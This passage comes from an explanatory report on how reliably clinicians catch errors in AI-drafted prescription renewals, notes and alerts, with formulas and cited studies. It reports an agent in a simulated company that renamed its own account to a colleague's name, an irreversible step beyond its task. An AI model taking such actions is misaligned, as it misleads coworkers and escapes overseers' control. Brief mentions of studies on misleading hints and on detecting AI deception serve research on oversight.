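If this is roughly right, a fixed *c* is a poor assumption even for a perfectly attentive reviewer. However, the model allows only one important error per draft and assumes that every repair works. It also leaves out false alarms, so it gives no value for *f*. The logarithm depends on the assumed detection curve.

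Lijo draws four predictions from it:

- Checking time should fall with the logarithm of the error rate, so that going from 10% to 1% saves as much time as going from 1% to 0.1%, provided the stakes still justify checking.
- Well-informed reviewers should let through the same share of errors when the AI improves.
- Making outputs easier to verify should reduce both escaped errors and total time, whereas better accuracy alone should mainly save time.
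- Reviewers who trust the AI too much should be faster and worse.

With the example values, someone who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each draft but adds about 33 minutes to everyone's combined time. Underestimating its reliability by the same factor adds only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested the first and last predictions on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in short financial briefs. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more if errors were more common, but it looked up either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews, so its effort did not rise smoothly as the model predicts. When the true rate was 30% but the reviewer was told 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It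 let none through when told the true rate. Adding a warning that the 3% figure was unverified did not help. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, and because the instructions included the time values, it partly tested whether an AI can do the arithmetic.

People may not know the error rate that the model requires them to know. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Participants were told that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. Only 12.5% of participants reported the decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes.

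In the last block, the AI's suggestions were all wrong, so participants could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite answer. They got 58% right, which is also their catch rate because the task had only two answers. Real malfunctions may be subtler, and in a clinic the physician would know more about the patient. But a modeller should not assume that *c* will rise when *e* suddenly rises.

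### Finding errors that seldom occur

Radiology provides the best test of whether experts miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service. They spread these over nine months, so only about 1% of the cases radiologists saw had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

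The two settings differed in cancer frequency, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Greater reluctance to call a case abnormal is probably part of the explanation, but these rates also imply that *d′*, a measure of the ability to tell cases with and without cancer apart, fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants in a laboratory search task with controlled target frequency missed 7%, 16% and 30% of targets when targets appeared 50%, 10% and 1% of the time.

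Other studies did not find the effect. According to *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found that radiologists looked longer when they expected more disease but were no more accurate. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reports that they spent 8–10 seconds on a normal film when they expected 30% of films to be abnormal and 17–18 seconds when they expected 73%. Even 30% is far from rare, so these experiments may have missed an effect that appears at 1%. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became more reluctant to report fractures when fractures were rare, but clinicians from other specialties became more willing.

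Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells, then reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20%. When participants were told after each answer whether it was right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The renewing physician gets little feedback, but other studies suggest that knowing errors are rare can have the same effect. Telling her that the agent is 99% accurate might therefore reduce the share of its errors that she catches.

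Long sessions may do less harm than people expect. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined how 360 experts read mammograms from over a million women. Over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts' average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds and the share of women they recalled for tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, but they found just as many cancers. Recalls rose again after a break.

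These were specialists who set their own pace. A Norwegian study also found a small drop in cancers detected and a larger drop in false alarms. Still, a modeller should not automatically lower *c* for the end of a long session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose.

### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue means ignoring alerts because there are too many or most are irrelevant. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where alerts interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month, taking about 71 hours of their time. That is less than five seconds per alert, which is enough time to dismiss it but not to open a chart.

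Hospitals often judge alert fatigue by the override rate, but a high rate can also result from clinicians correctly dismissing unimportant alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre that sent 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant, so a clinician with perfect judgement would have overridden 92% of them.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. They propose identifying alert fatigue by looking for a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For correct alerts, this fall would appear in a model as a rising *f*.

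The best remedy for wrongly overridden alerts depends on why clinicians override them. Ray and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than other types, although these did not have the highest override rate overall. General fatigue should affect all types of alert, so the clinicians may have underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, making the severity clearer might help more than sending fewer alerts.

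There is no dependable curve for how alert volume affects *f*. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* provides the closest evidence. British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study was cross-sectional and relied partly on self-reports, so it cannot show that the alerts caused these differences.

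### Editing drafts and handling the results

The time a clinician spends on a drafted message depends largely on how much they rewrite. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on nearly all of 146,000 portal conversations from a rural US health system linked to Dartmouth College. They evaluated the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated what the clinician would have to add or delete. The best models reduced estimated editing by 25–26%.

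Using another clinician's reply as the draft reduced editing by only 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and a clinic should not take heavy editing as a sign that *e* is high. But some differences matter clinically. Models without special adaptation asked about symptoms in 2% of replies, while clinicians did so in 36%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea. The draft discussed her acid reflux drug and her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

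The article also says that editing may take physicians longer than writing, but the study did not measure time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts help substantially only if physicians edit less than 30% of the content, and that editing 75% may take longer than starting over. If that is right, even the best models in the study might save little time. But Burdick's colleagues say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. A workflow model should therefore use separate times for short and long drafts, and allow for some drafts taking longer to edit than the message would take to write.

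Saving time at one step can also create a queue at the next. Suppose the renewal agent holds 24 of the clinic's 240 daily requests until the patient has a blood test, and a nurse has to phone each patient. If she can make 20 calls a day, 80 patients will be waiting for a call after 20 working days, however quickly the physician approves the other requests.

Hospital leaders described the same problem at a panel in April 2026, according to *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* in Becker's Hospital Review. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care warned against scanning every patient for a disease without enough appointments to treat those who have it. At Jefferson Health, staff built an AI tool to search a year of MRI scans for possible neurological conditions, but Luis Taveras said the team was too small to handle the results. Pfeffer wants hospitals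 to calculate the extra demand before launching a tool. To do this in a workflow model, every later step needs its own arrival rate and capacity.

### Making the catch rate depend on load and error frequency

Suppose the renewal clinic tests its physicians on 160 proposals each, 20 of them wrong, and allows two minutes per proposal. It measures *c* at 60%, *f* at 5% and *r* at 90%. The live agent is wrong 2% of the time, so the odds that a live proposal is wrong are 1 to 49, one-seventh of the test's odds of 1 to 7.

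The laboratory figures suggest a rough correction for rarity. When the odds of a target fell tenfold, *z*(*c*), the catch rate's position on a standard bell curve, fell by about 0.5. In the mammography study it fell by about 0.3. With the larger figure,

*z*(*c*) = 0.25 − 0.5 × log₁₀(7) = −0.17,

which makes *c* 43%. If the physician has only become more reluctant to reject, *z*(*f*) falls by the same amount and *f* drops to 1.9%.

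Now suppose half the proposals arrive in busy hours, when she has one minute for each. According to the review-time curve, she catches two-thirds as many errors in one minute as in two. The table is based on the assumption that she also rejects two-thirds as many correct proposals.

| Assumption | *c* | *f* | Wrong proposals approved per 1,000 | All bad outcomes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates from the test | 60% | 5% | 8 | 14 |
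| Errors are rarer | 43% | 1.9% | 11 | 14 |
| Half arrive in busy hours | 50% | 4.2% | 10 | 15 |
| Both | 36% | 1.6% | 13 | 15 |

The total hardly changes, because a physician who rejects less also rejects fewer correct proposals. But she approves 13 wrong proposals instead of 8, which matters if a wrong dose does more harm than a delayed renewal. The total is stable only if *f* falls. If *f* stays at 5%, the total in the last row rises to about 18 bad outcomes, so review yields a net reduction of fewer than two from the agent's 20 errors, instead of about six.

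The clinic can easily check the effect of time by running its test at both speeds. Checking the effect of rarity takes far more work, because a test with 100 wrong proposals at a 2% error rate needs 5,000 reviews. Until it has those data, the clinic could run the model once with no correction for rarity, since some studies found no effect, and once with the laboratory figure of 0.5.

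## Tracing errors between people and AI

The review formula covers one proposal and one reviewer. In the invented renewal clinic, though, a receptionist may type in the wrong dose before the agent sees the request, or an AI scribe may leave a side effect out of the last visit note. The clinic might also add an AI check that screens each proposal before the physician reads it. A model has to combine all these steps to predict which errors reach patients, and its prediction depends heavily on whether the steps tend to fail on the same cases.

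### Combining the reliability of several steps

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) defines a step's reliability as the probability that its output is acceptable, and gives rules for combining steps. In the table, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the reliabilities of two steps.

| Arrangement | Combined reliability | If each step is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence, where each step uses the previous output | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ* | 81% for two steps |
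| Parallel, both outputs needed | *p*₁*p*₂ | 81% |
| Parallel, one correct output is enough | 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) | 99% |
| Loop of *K* rounds, both steps right every time | (*p*₁*p*₂)*ᴷ* | 53% for three rounds |

The average time for a sequence is the sum of its steps' average times, while a parallel arrangement takes as long as its slower step. A loop of *K* rounds takes *K* times as long as a single round.

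Long sequences lose reliability quickly. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) calculate in *GraphFlow* that ten independent steps, each 90% reliable, all succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). For the whole sequence to reach 90%, each step would have to be about 99% reliable. They work for MedFlow, which is building a workflow system meant to reduce such failures, and they acknowledge that real steps seldom fail independently. One outage can stop several steps, and a retry or a person can rescue a failed one. In a year-long pilot of an early version at three clinical sites, 97% of 8,728 runs finished. This completion rate is little guide to errors, since a workflow can finish even if it renews the wrong drug.

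The sequence rule suits steps that all have to work, such as typing in the request, finding the right patient and sending the order. It does not suit a reviewer, because it assumes that a later step cannot repair an earlier one, so adding a physician who is less than 100% reliable always lowers the calculated overall reliability. The "one is enough" rule fits a second check better. If the AI check catches 90% of wrong proposals and the physician catches 60%, together they catch 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 96%, assuming their misses are independent. The clinic must act on a warning from either one to get this benefit, so false alarms accumulate too. If each wrongly stops 5% of correct proposals, together they stop almost 10%.

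The loop rule is too pessimistic for the same reason. Yang and Zhu's version requires both steps to be right in every round, so extra rounds always make the result worse, whereas people usually build loops so that a later round can correct an earlier one. Suppose one agent drafts a message and another criticises it. If each round corrects a share *g* of wrong drafts and spoils a share *b* of correct ones, then

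new error rate = (1 − *g*) × old error rate + *b* × (1 − old error rate).

With *g* at 50% and *b* at 2%, an error rate of 10% falls to 6.8% after one round and 5.3% after two, but it never falls below *b* / (*g* + *b*), which is 3.8%. If the critic has the same incomplete information as the writer, *g* will probably be small, and extra rounds will mostly add time and new mistakes.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

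Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the physician is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the AI check has missed. But both may rely on the same summary. If it omits this morning's high potassium result, a proposal to renew a drug that raises potassium will look fine to both. The physician may also read less carefully because she knows the proposal has already passed a check.

Nuclear engineers have a formula for this. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), published as a handbook in 1983, defines five levels of dependence, meaning the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. If *k* is the probability that the second check fails when nothing links it to the first, then

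probability that the second fails after the first has failed = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

The weight *a* is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The table applies the formula to an AI check that misses 10% of errors and a physician who misses 40%.

| Dependence | Share of the AI check's misses that the physician also misses | Share of all errors that pass both |
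|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40% | 4.0% |
| Low | 43% | 4.3% |
| Moderate | 49% | 4.9% |
| High | 70% | 7.0% |
| Complete | 100% | 10.0% |

Under complete dependence, the physician still catches 60% of all errors, but the AI check has already caught every one of them.

A modeller can misuse the formula in two ways. The first is to start with the physician's 40% miss rate and treat the AI check as the second step. With complete dependence, the formula would then show 40% of errors getting through, which is impossible if the AI check misses only 10%. The calculation should therefore start with the check that misses less. The second mistake is to count dependence twice. If the clinic measured the physician's miss rate only on errors that had already passed the AI check, that rate includes any dependence, and the clinic can multiply the two miss rates.

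The weights themselves have little behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that they had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades although the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park show how to estimate *a* from data instead:

*a* = (*m* − *wk*) / [*w*(1 − *k*)],

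where *w* is the number of cases in which the first check failed and *m* the number in which both did. Suppose the clinic plants 200 wrong proposals in a test and shows them all to both checks. The AI check misses 20, and the physician misses 12 of those 20. With *k* at 40%, *a* is 4/12, or 33%, which lies between moderate and high. The estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%. The true value of *a* could be anywhere from zero to about 64%.

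Yang and Park's own data have the same weakness. They studied students starting up a simulated nuclear plant, and their published estimates range from 20% to 100%, each based on one or two trials in which both actions failed. In their preliminary analysis, dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the control display. This is weak evidence about clinics, but it fits the idea that a shared screen can link people's errors.

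A clinic can sometimes estimate the dependence between the two checks from its cause. Suppose that half of the AI check's misses involve a fact missing from the summary, and that the physician reads only the summary. Those errors, 5% of the total, pass both checks. If the checks are otherwise independent, about another 1.8% of errors also pass both. The total is then 6.8%, close to THERP's figure for high dependence. A third check that used the same summary could catch only some of the 1.8%. Showing the physician the original laboratory results could reduce the 5%.

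Using a different person does not guarantee independence either. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that new information does more to break dependence than a long delay or a different crew. In their example, operators of a reactor losing coolant might overlook the falling level, but the pumps would later start to malfunction and set off alarms, so Whaley and Kelly treat the next action as independent of the first failure. In the renewal clinic, a second physician who reads the same summary brings no new information, but a nurse who phones the patient might.

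### AI errors that enter the record

An AI error in a visit note can outlast the task that produced it. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note, which the clinician edits and signs. The note then becomes part of the record, and an agent that reads it months later may treat every line as something the clinician established, including any errors the clinician missed.

Omissions seem to be the most common problem in notes drafted by AI scribes, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found at least one omission by each of the six products it tested for primary care. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) explain that clinicians may not notice an omission because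 the draft reads well without the missing fact, and they often have to check it from memory, perhaps after several similar consultations. They also warn that a scribe could turn a tentative discussion into a definite plan, and that people who use the note later cannot go back to the conversation. Their article is a viewpoint, so it does not show how often these problems occur.

Strange errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe finding "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft. Their software also transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as Dutch words meaning that the patient reports no fun. In a more worrying example, from *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe processing video of simulated medication histories recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". That entry suggests someone has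 already asked about allergies, whereas an empty field might prompt a clinician to ask.

That scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. But if each history contained 30 data points and errors occurred independently at that rate, nearly half the histories would contain an error. The real share may be lower because the mistakes came in clusters, including nine wrong dates of birth.

Doctors notice many errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used these tools, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. The survey can't show what share of errors doctors catch, because they can't report the ones they overlooked.

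Suppose a patient at the renewal clinic says she stopped her water tablets in March because they made her dizzy. The scribe leaves this out, the clinician signs the note, and the tablets stay on her medication list. When an automatic refill request arrives, the agent proposes to renew them. The AI check confirms that the proposal matches the record, and the physician reads a summary with the same information. The agent, the AI check and the physician's review agree, but they all rely on the same incorrect medication list.

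A log of this case would probably list the error under the renewal agent, even though the agent read the record correctly. If many errors start this way, a better renewal agent will barely reduce *e*. The clinic should record where each error entered the workflow as well as where someone found it.

### People's errors that mislead the AI

AI can also repeat people's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreting errors, 10 in the patient's words and 10 in the clinician's. One commercial scribe repeated 11 of the errors in its notes, 8 from the patient's words and 3 from the clinician's. Another repeated 12, 10 from the patient's words and 2 from the clinician's. The scribes may have repeated fewer errors in the clinician's words because they could also use what the clinician had originally said.

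A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language would struggle to catch an interpreter's errors in the scribe's note, because she heard the same interpreter as the scribe. For some of these errors, the signing clinician may almost always miss what the scribe misses.

Patients can also leave things out or start from a false belief. Preston and colleagues point to evidence that some patients are less comfortable discussing subjects such as substance use when a scribe is recording. Morris and colleagues cite Cancer-Myth, a test in which patients' questions contain false assumptions, and report that language models often failed to correct dangerous assumptions. Newer models may do better. The renewal clinic could estimate how often patients give incomplete answers by having a nurse phone a random sample of them and comparing their answers with what they told the agent.

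In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how a hint affects a team of diagnostic agents. Despite the title, no people took part. Five agents running on GPT-4.1, now an old model, played a patient, a doctor, a specialist, a source of test results and the person giving the hint. The cases came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The doctor agent talked to the patient for ten turns and could then consult the specialist for up to five more.

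The researchers inserted the hint where the doctor agent's diagnosis had shifted most from one turn to the next, because they expected its reasoning to be least stable there. Each hint named a specialty and a group of diseases, such as dermatology and skin cysts, and some also gave reasons. The agent that wrote the hints knew the correct diagnosis, so it could write right or wrong ones as needed.

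In the main test, the doctor agent was right 50% of the time without a hint. Correct hints raised this to 56%, or 60% when they included reasons, and wrong hints lowered it to 48%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system was just as sensitive to misleading hints as to helpful ones. The results hardly support that, because a fall of 2 percentage points would be a single case if the test had 50 cases, as a related experiment with the same baseline did.

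A smaller experiment with 25 cases suggests greater harm. A wrong hint during the conversation with the patient cut accuracy from a baseline of 60% to 32%. A wrong hint during the specialist consultation cut it to 40%, or 48% if the hint included reasons. Early misinformation may therefore do more damage, although the difference between 32% and 40% is only two cases. Based on these results, a modeller could assume that a wrong hint makes the agents miss anywhere from about 4% to nearly half of the answers they would have got right. The abstract also reports improvements of up to 40% from correct hints, but these seem to come from comparisons with a baseline of 19% on small sets of unstable cases.

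Wrong hints led the doctor agent to order more tests and disagree more often with the specialist, so a clinic could treat sudden disagreement between agents after a person has contributed as a possible warning sign. Correct hints led the doctor agent to settle on a diagnosis sooner, sometimes without consulting the specialist.

In the study, accuracy with a correct hint was 46% when the patient's smoking history was unknown and about 65% when it was known, but the groups were small and the pattern was different for drug use. All the agents ran on the same model, so a more varied team might have been harder to mislead.

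### How errors spread in long runs

When an agent works through many steps, one wrong fact can cause several kinds of problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these problems in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems that answered questions or wrote software. The examples in the table come from the invented clinic. The counts overlap because a run could have several problems.

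| Problem | Meaning | Example | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | More steps give more chances for a new error | The agent looks up 40 results for one patient and misreads one | 38 |
| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong fact and reuses it | It stores "takes the tablets daily" after the patient has stopped | 74 |
| Drift | The work moves away from a stated goal, plan or policy | The agent starts approving overdue blood tests that the clinic's policy says to hold | 36 |
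| Cascade | One error influences several later events | A wrong kidney result changes the doses of three drugs | 23 |

Each kind of error calls for a different response. Shortening the task reduces exposure but does not fix a contaminated record, which requires correcting the stored fact. To catch drift, somebody has to compare the current work with the original instructions. After a cascade, the clinic must find every decision that used the wrong result, which it can do only if it logged what each step read.

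The errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the wrong information that had caused the problem.

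These figures probably make agents look worse at using evidence than they are, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered. The labelling was also done by an AI model, Claude, with no test of agreement between human raters. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label, though the two labels marked slightly different things. The collections of runs date from 2025 and contain no human participants, so the percentages should not be used in a clinical model.

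The importance of recovering from errors carries over more easily. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of causing permanent failure. If nothing corrects errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, about 60% survive, even though new errors are just as likely.

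### Where a check does most good

A check prevents more harm if it comes before other steps copy the error. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 1,000 visit notes contain a wrong fact about a drug, and four later tasks use each note: a renewal, a referral letter, an interaction check and a reminder. Without checking, 80 tasks start from a wrong fact. A check at signing that catches half the errors prevents 40 of these. The same check at the renewal step prevents 10, unless whoever finds the error also corrects the note.

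The clinician who signs the note also has better evidence, since she was in the room and may still be able to ask the patient. But checking every line takes time, and many lines will never affect another decision. It makes sense for her to concentrate on checking the facts that other steps reuse, such as drugs, doses and allergies, and to leave the rest unchecked until somebody needs them.

Another good place is just before an action becomes irreversible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

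For the same reason, an agent should check whether an action went through before retrying it. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after a confirmation was lost duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Before the renewal agent resends an order, it should check the pharmacy's system for the first one.

Whoever checks the work needs access to the original evidence. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers corrupted the messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure completed 53% of their tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%, because the flat structure let evidence travel by another route. Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have reached the errors in their 95 runs. An independent judge who read the unused evidence could have reached 74%, while restoring the agent's earlier state would have been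 enough in 37%. Nobody has rerun the tasks with these safeguards to see whether they work.

For the renewal clinic, this means storing the source and date with each fact. A reviewer can follow up "Patient told the nurse by phone, 3 March", but not "taking daily" copied from an older note. When the patient comes to collect her tablets, the pharmacist can also ask which ones she is taking. Her answer doesn't depend on the record, and the clinic can still cancel the order at that point.

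## Deciding which cases go to a clinician

The clinic can save much of the physician's time by sending her only the requests where her review is likely to do enough good. It can choose these case by case with the same rule used for financial documents, which weighs the cost of checking a document against the loss from an error.

Suppose the AI's answer to a particular case has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a person who took the case would end up with a wrong answer with probability *q*. If a wrong answer does harm *L* and the person's time costs *k*, the clinic should defer the case when

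(*p* − *q*)*L* > *k*,

which means that the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of review. A high *p* alone does not justify sending the case. If nobody has measured the patient's potassium, *q* may be as high as *p*, and the patient needs a blood test more than a second opinion.

The renewing physician starts from the agent's proposal, so *q* depends on how she responds to it. Putting *p* in place of the average error rate *e* in the review formula gives

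harm avoided = [*pcr* − (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *r*)]*L*.

With *c* at 60%, *f* at 5% and *r* at 90%, this is (0.545*p* − 0.005)*L*. Harm and review time need a common unit, so suppose the clinic decides that preventing an ordinary wrong renewal is worth 200 minutes of a physician's time, a wrong blood thinner 2,000 minutes and a wrong skin cream 20. These values don't come from the formula, and patients might choose different ones. The table applies them to an invented day with 240 requests.

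| Request | Number | *p* | *L* (minutes) | Harm avoided per review (minutes) | Time per review (minutes) | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | 40 | 4% | 20 | 0.3 | 2 | No |
| Blood pressure tablets, tests up to date | 120 | 1% | 200 | 0.1 | 2 | No |
| Blood pressure tablets, tests overdue | 50 | 10% | 200 | 9.9 | 2 | Yes |
| Blood thinner | 20 | 2% | 2,000 | 11.8 | 2 | Yes |
| Conflicting records | 10 | 30% | 200 | 31.7 | 10 | Yes |

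The physician now reviews 80 requests in four hours instead of 240 in more than nine. The clinic has to be willing to let about three wrong proposals a day go out unreviewed. The blood thinner proposals are half as likely to be wrong as the skin cream proposals, but the physician sees them because a mistake would do 100 times as much harm. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would have sent her the skin cream proposals first.

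### When the reviewer runs out of time

If the physician has only two hours, the clinic should rank requests by the harm avoided per minute of review and work down the list until time runs out. Blood thinner requests rank first at 5.9, followed by requests with overdue tests at about 5 and those with conflicting records at 3.2. In two hours, the physician can review all 20 blood thinner requests and 40 of the 50 with overdue tests. Each request with conflicting records would benefit most from review, but takes as long to review as five of the others, so the physician reviews none of them.

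Reviewing the last request she gets to avoids about five minutes of harm per minute of her time. The basic rule requires only one minute of harm avoided per minute, so this clinic would gain a lot from more reviewing hours. Until then, the agent should hold the leftover requests for the next day if the patients have enough tablets. Releasing them would mean treating them as safe just because nobody had time to review them. The ranking also assumes that the clinic knows the whole day's requests in advance. When requests arrive one by one, she has to keep some time free for urgent ones, and each wait adds harm.

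### Telling which answers are likely to be wrong

This works only if the clinic can estimate *p* for each case. Suppose two agents are both right 80% of the time, a person is right 90% of the time, and the clinic sends that person the 30% of cases in which the agent is least confident. If the first agent is right in 90% of the cases it keeps, the system is right 90% of the time. If the second agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it is right in only 80% of the cases it keeps, and the system is right 83% of the time. With the second agent, the clinic could reach 90% only by sending every case to the person.

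Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this difference in 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit questions. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A threshold then decided which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person. If *s* is the share accepted, *a* the accuracy of accepted verdicts and *h* the success rate of human review, then

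reliability of the whole system = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*h*.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite its slightly better score.

The evaluators choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it and check it on another, to avoid a threshold that only suits the cases used to choose it. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability is above the target. But the audit study assumed a success rate for the human reviewers instead of measuring one, and 76% is far below what a clinic would want for prescriptions. Chatrath and colleagues also note that *h* can change with the threshold, since a stricter rule may leave people with harder cases. A clinic should therefore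 measure *h* on the cases its own rule would send to clinicians.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not depend on who answers next. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a program should decline to answer, given a fixed penalty for declining, and for decades most researchers treated handing a case to a person as that fixed penalty. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer" in 2018. Their system trains on the later decision-maker's record as well as its own, so it can keep a case it finds difficult or hand over a fairly easy one, depending on which of them would probably do better.

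Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a widely used version in 2020. They add "defer" to the program's list of possible answers. Each training case needs the correct answer and the expert's answer, and training minimises

−log(probability given to the correct answer) − *m* × log(probability given to "defer"),

where *m* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the program for being right. The second rewards it for deferring on cases the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the program learns to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than its own best answer is. That is the basic rule with equal harms and free review, and a designer can add the cost of the expert's time.

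Dvijotham and colleagues tested a related system on stored British mammograms and reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that it would have cut false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers.

A system's deferral decisions can become wrong when the clinicians change. Suppose a system has learned that Dr A is right about 95% of kidney patients, while the AI is right about 88%, so it sends her all of them. If she leaves and her replacement is right about 80%, the kidney cases the system defers are now less likely to be answered correctly than if the AI had kept them. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a more general model of expert behaviour, which lets a system defer to people whose answers were not in its training data. The method did better than earlier ones with unfamiliar experts on sets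 of medical images. The clinic would still have to notice if Dr A's own accuracy fell, for instance because she now saw only difficult cases and was tired.

A different failure occurs when the cases change. If the clinic adds a new drug, the agent may be confidently wrong about it, and a rule trained on the old drugs will pass those proposals without review. The clinic may not find out, because it checks only the cases that the rule sends to the physician. Sending the physician a small random share of the other cases would take some time but would show whether the estimates of *p* are still accurate.

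### Choosing between a person's answer and the AI's

Even without such changes, it can be hard to tell whose answer to use. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported 35,613 judgements by 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by an AI and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. Groups of three raters, voting without AI help, got 62.5% right, while Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%.

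The raters and Sonnet often failed on different questions. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so a perfect router, which always chose a correct answer when either side had one, would have scored 78.0%. The real routers scored far lower. Some chose whichever side was more confident, while others used trained predictions of whether the person and the AI would be right, much as learning to defer does. The study tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and type of help. Even when the best router for each combination was picked afterwards, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

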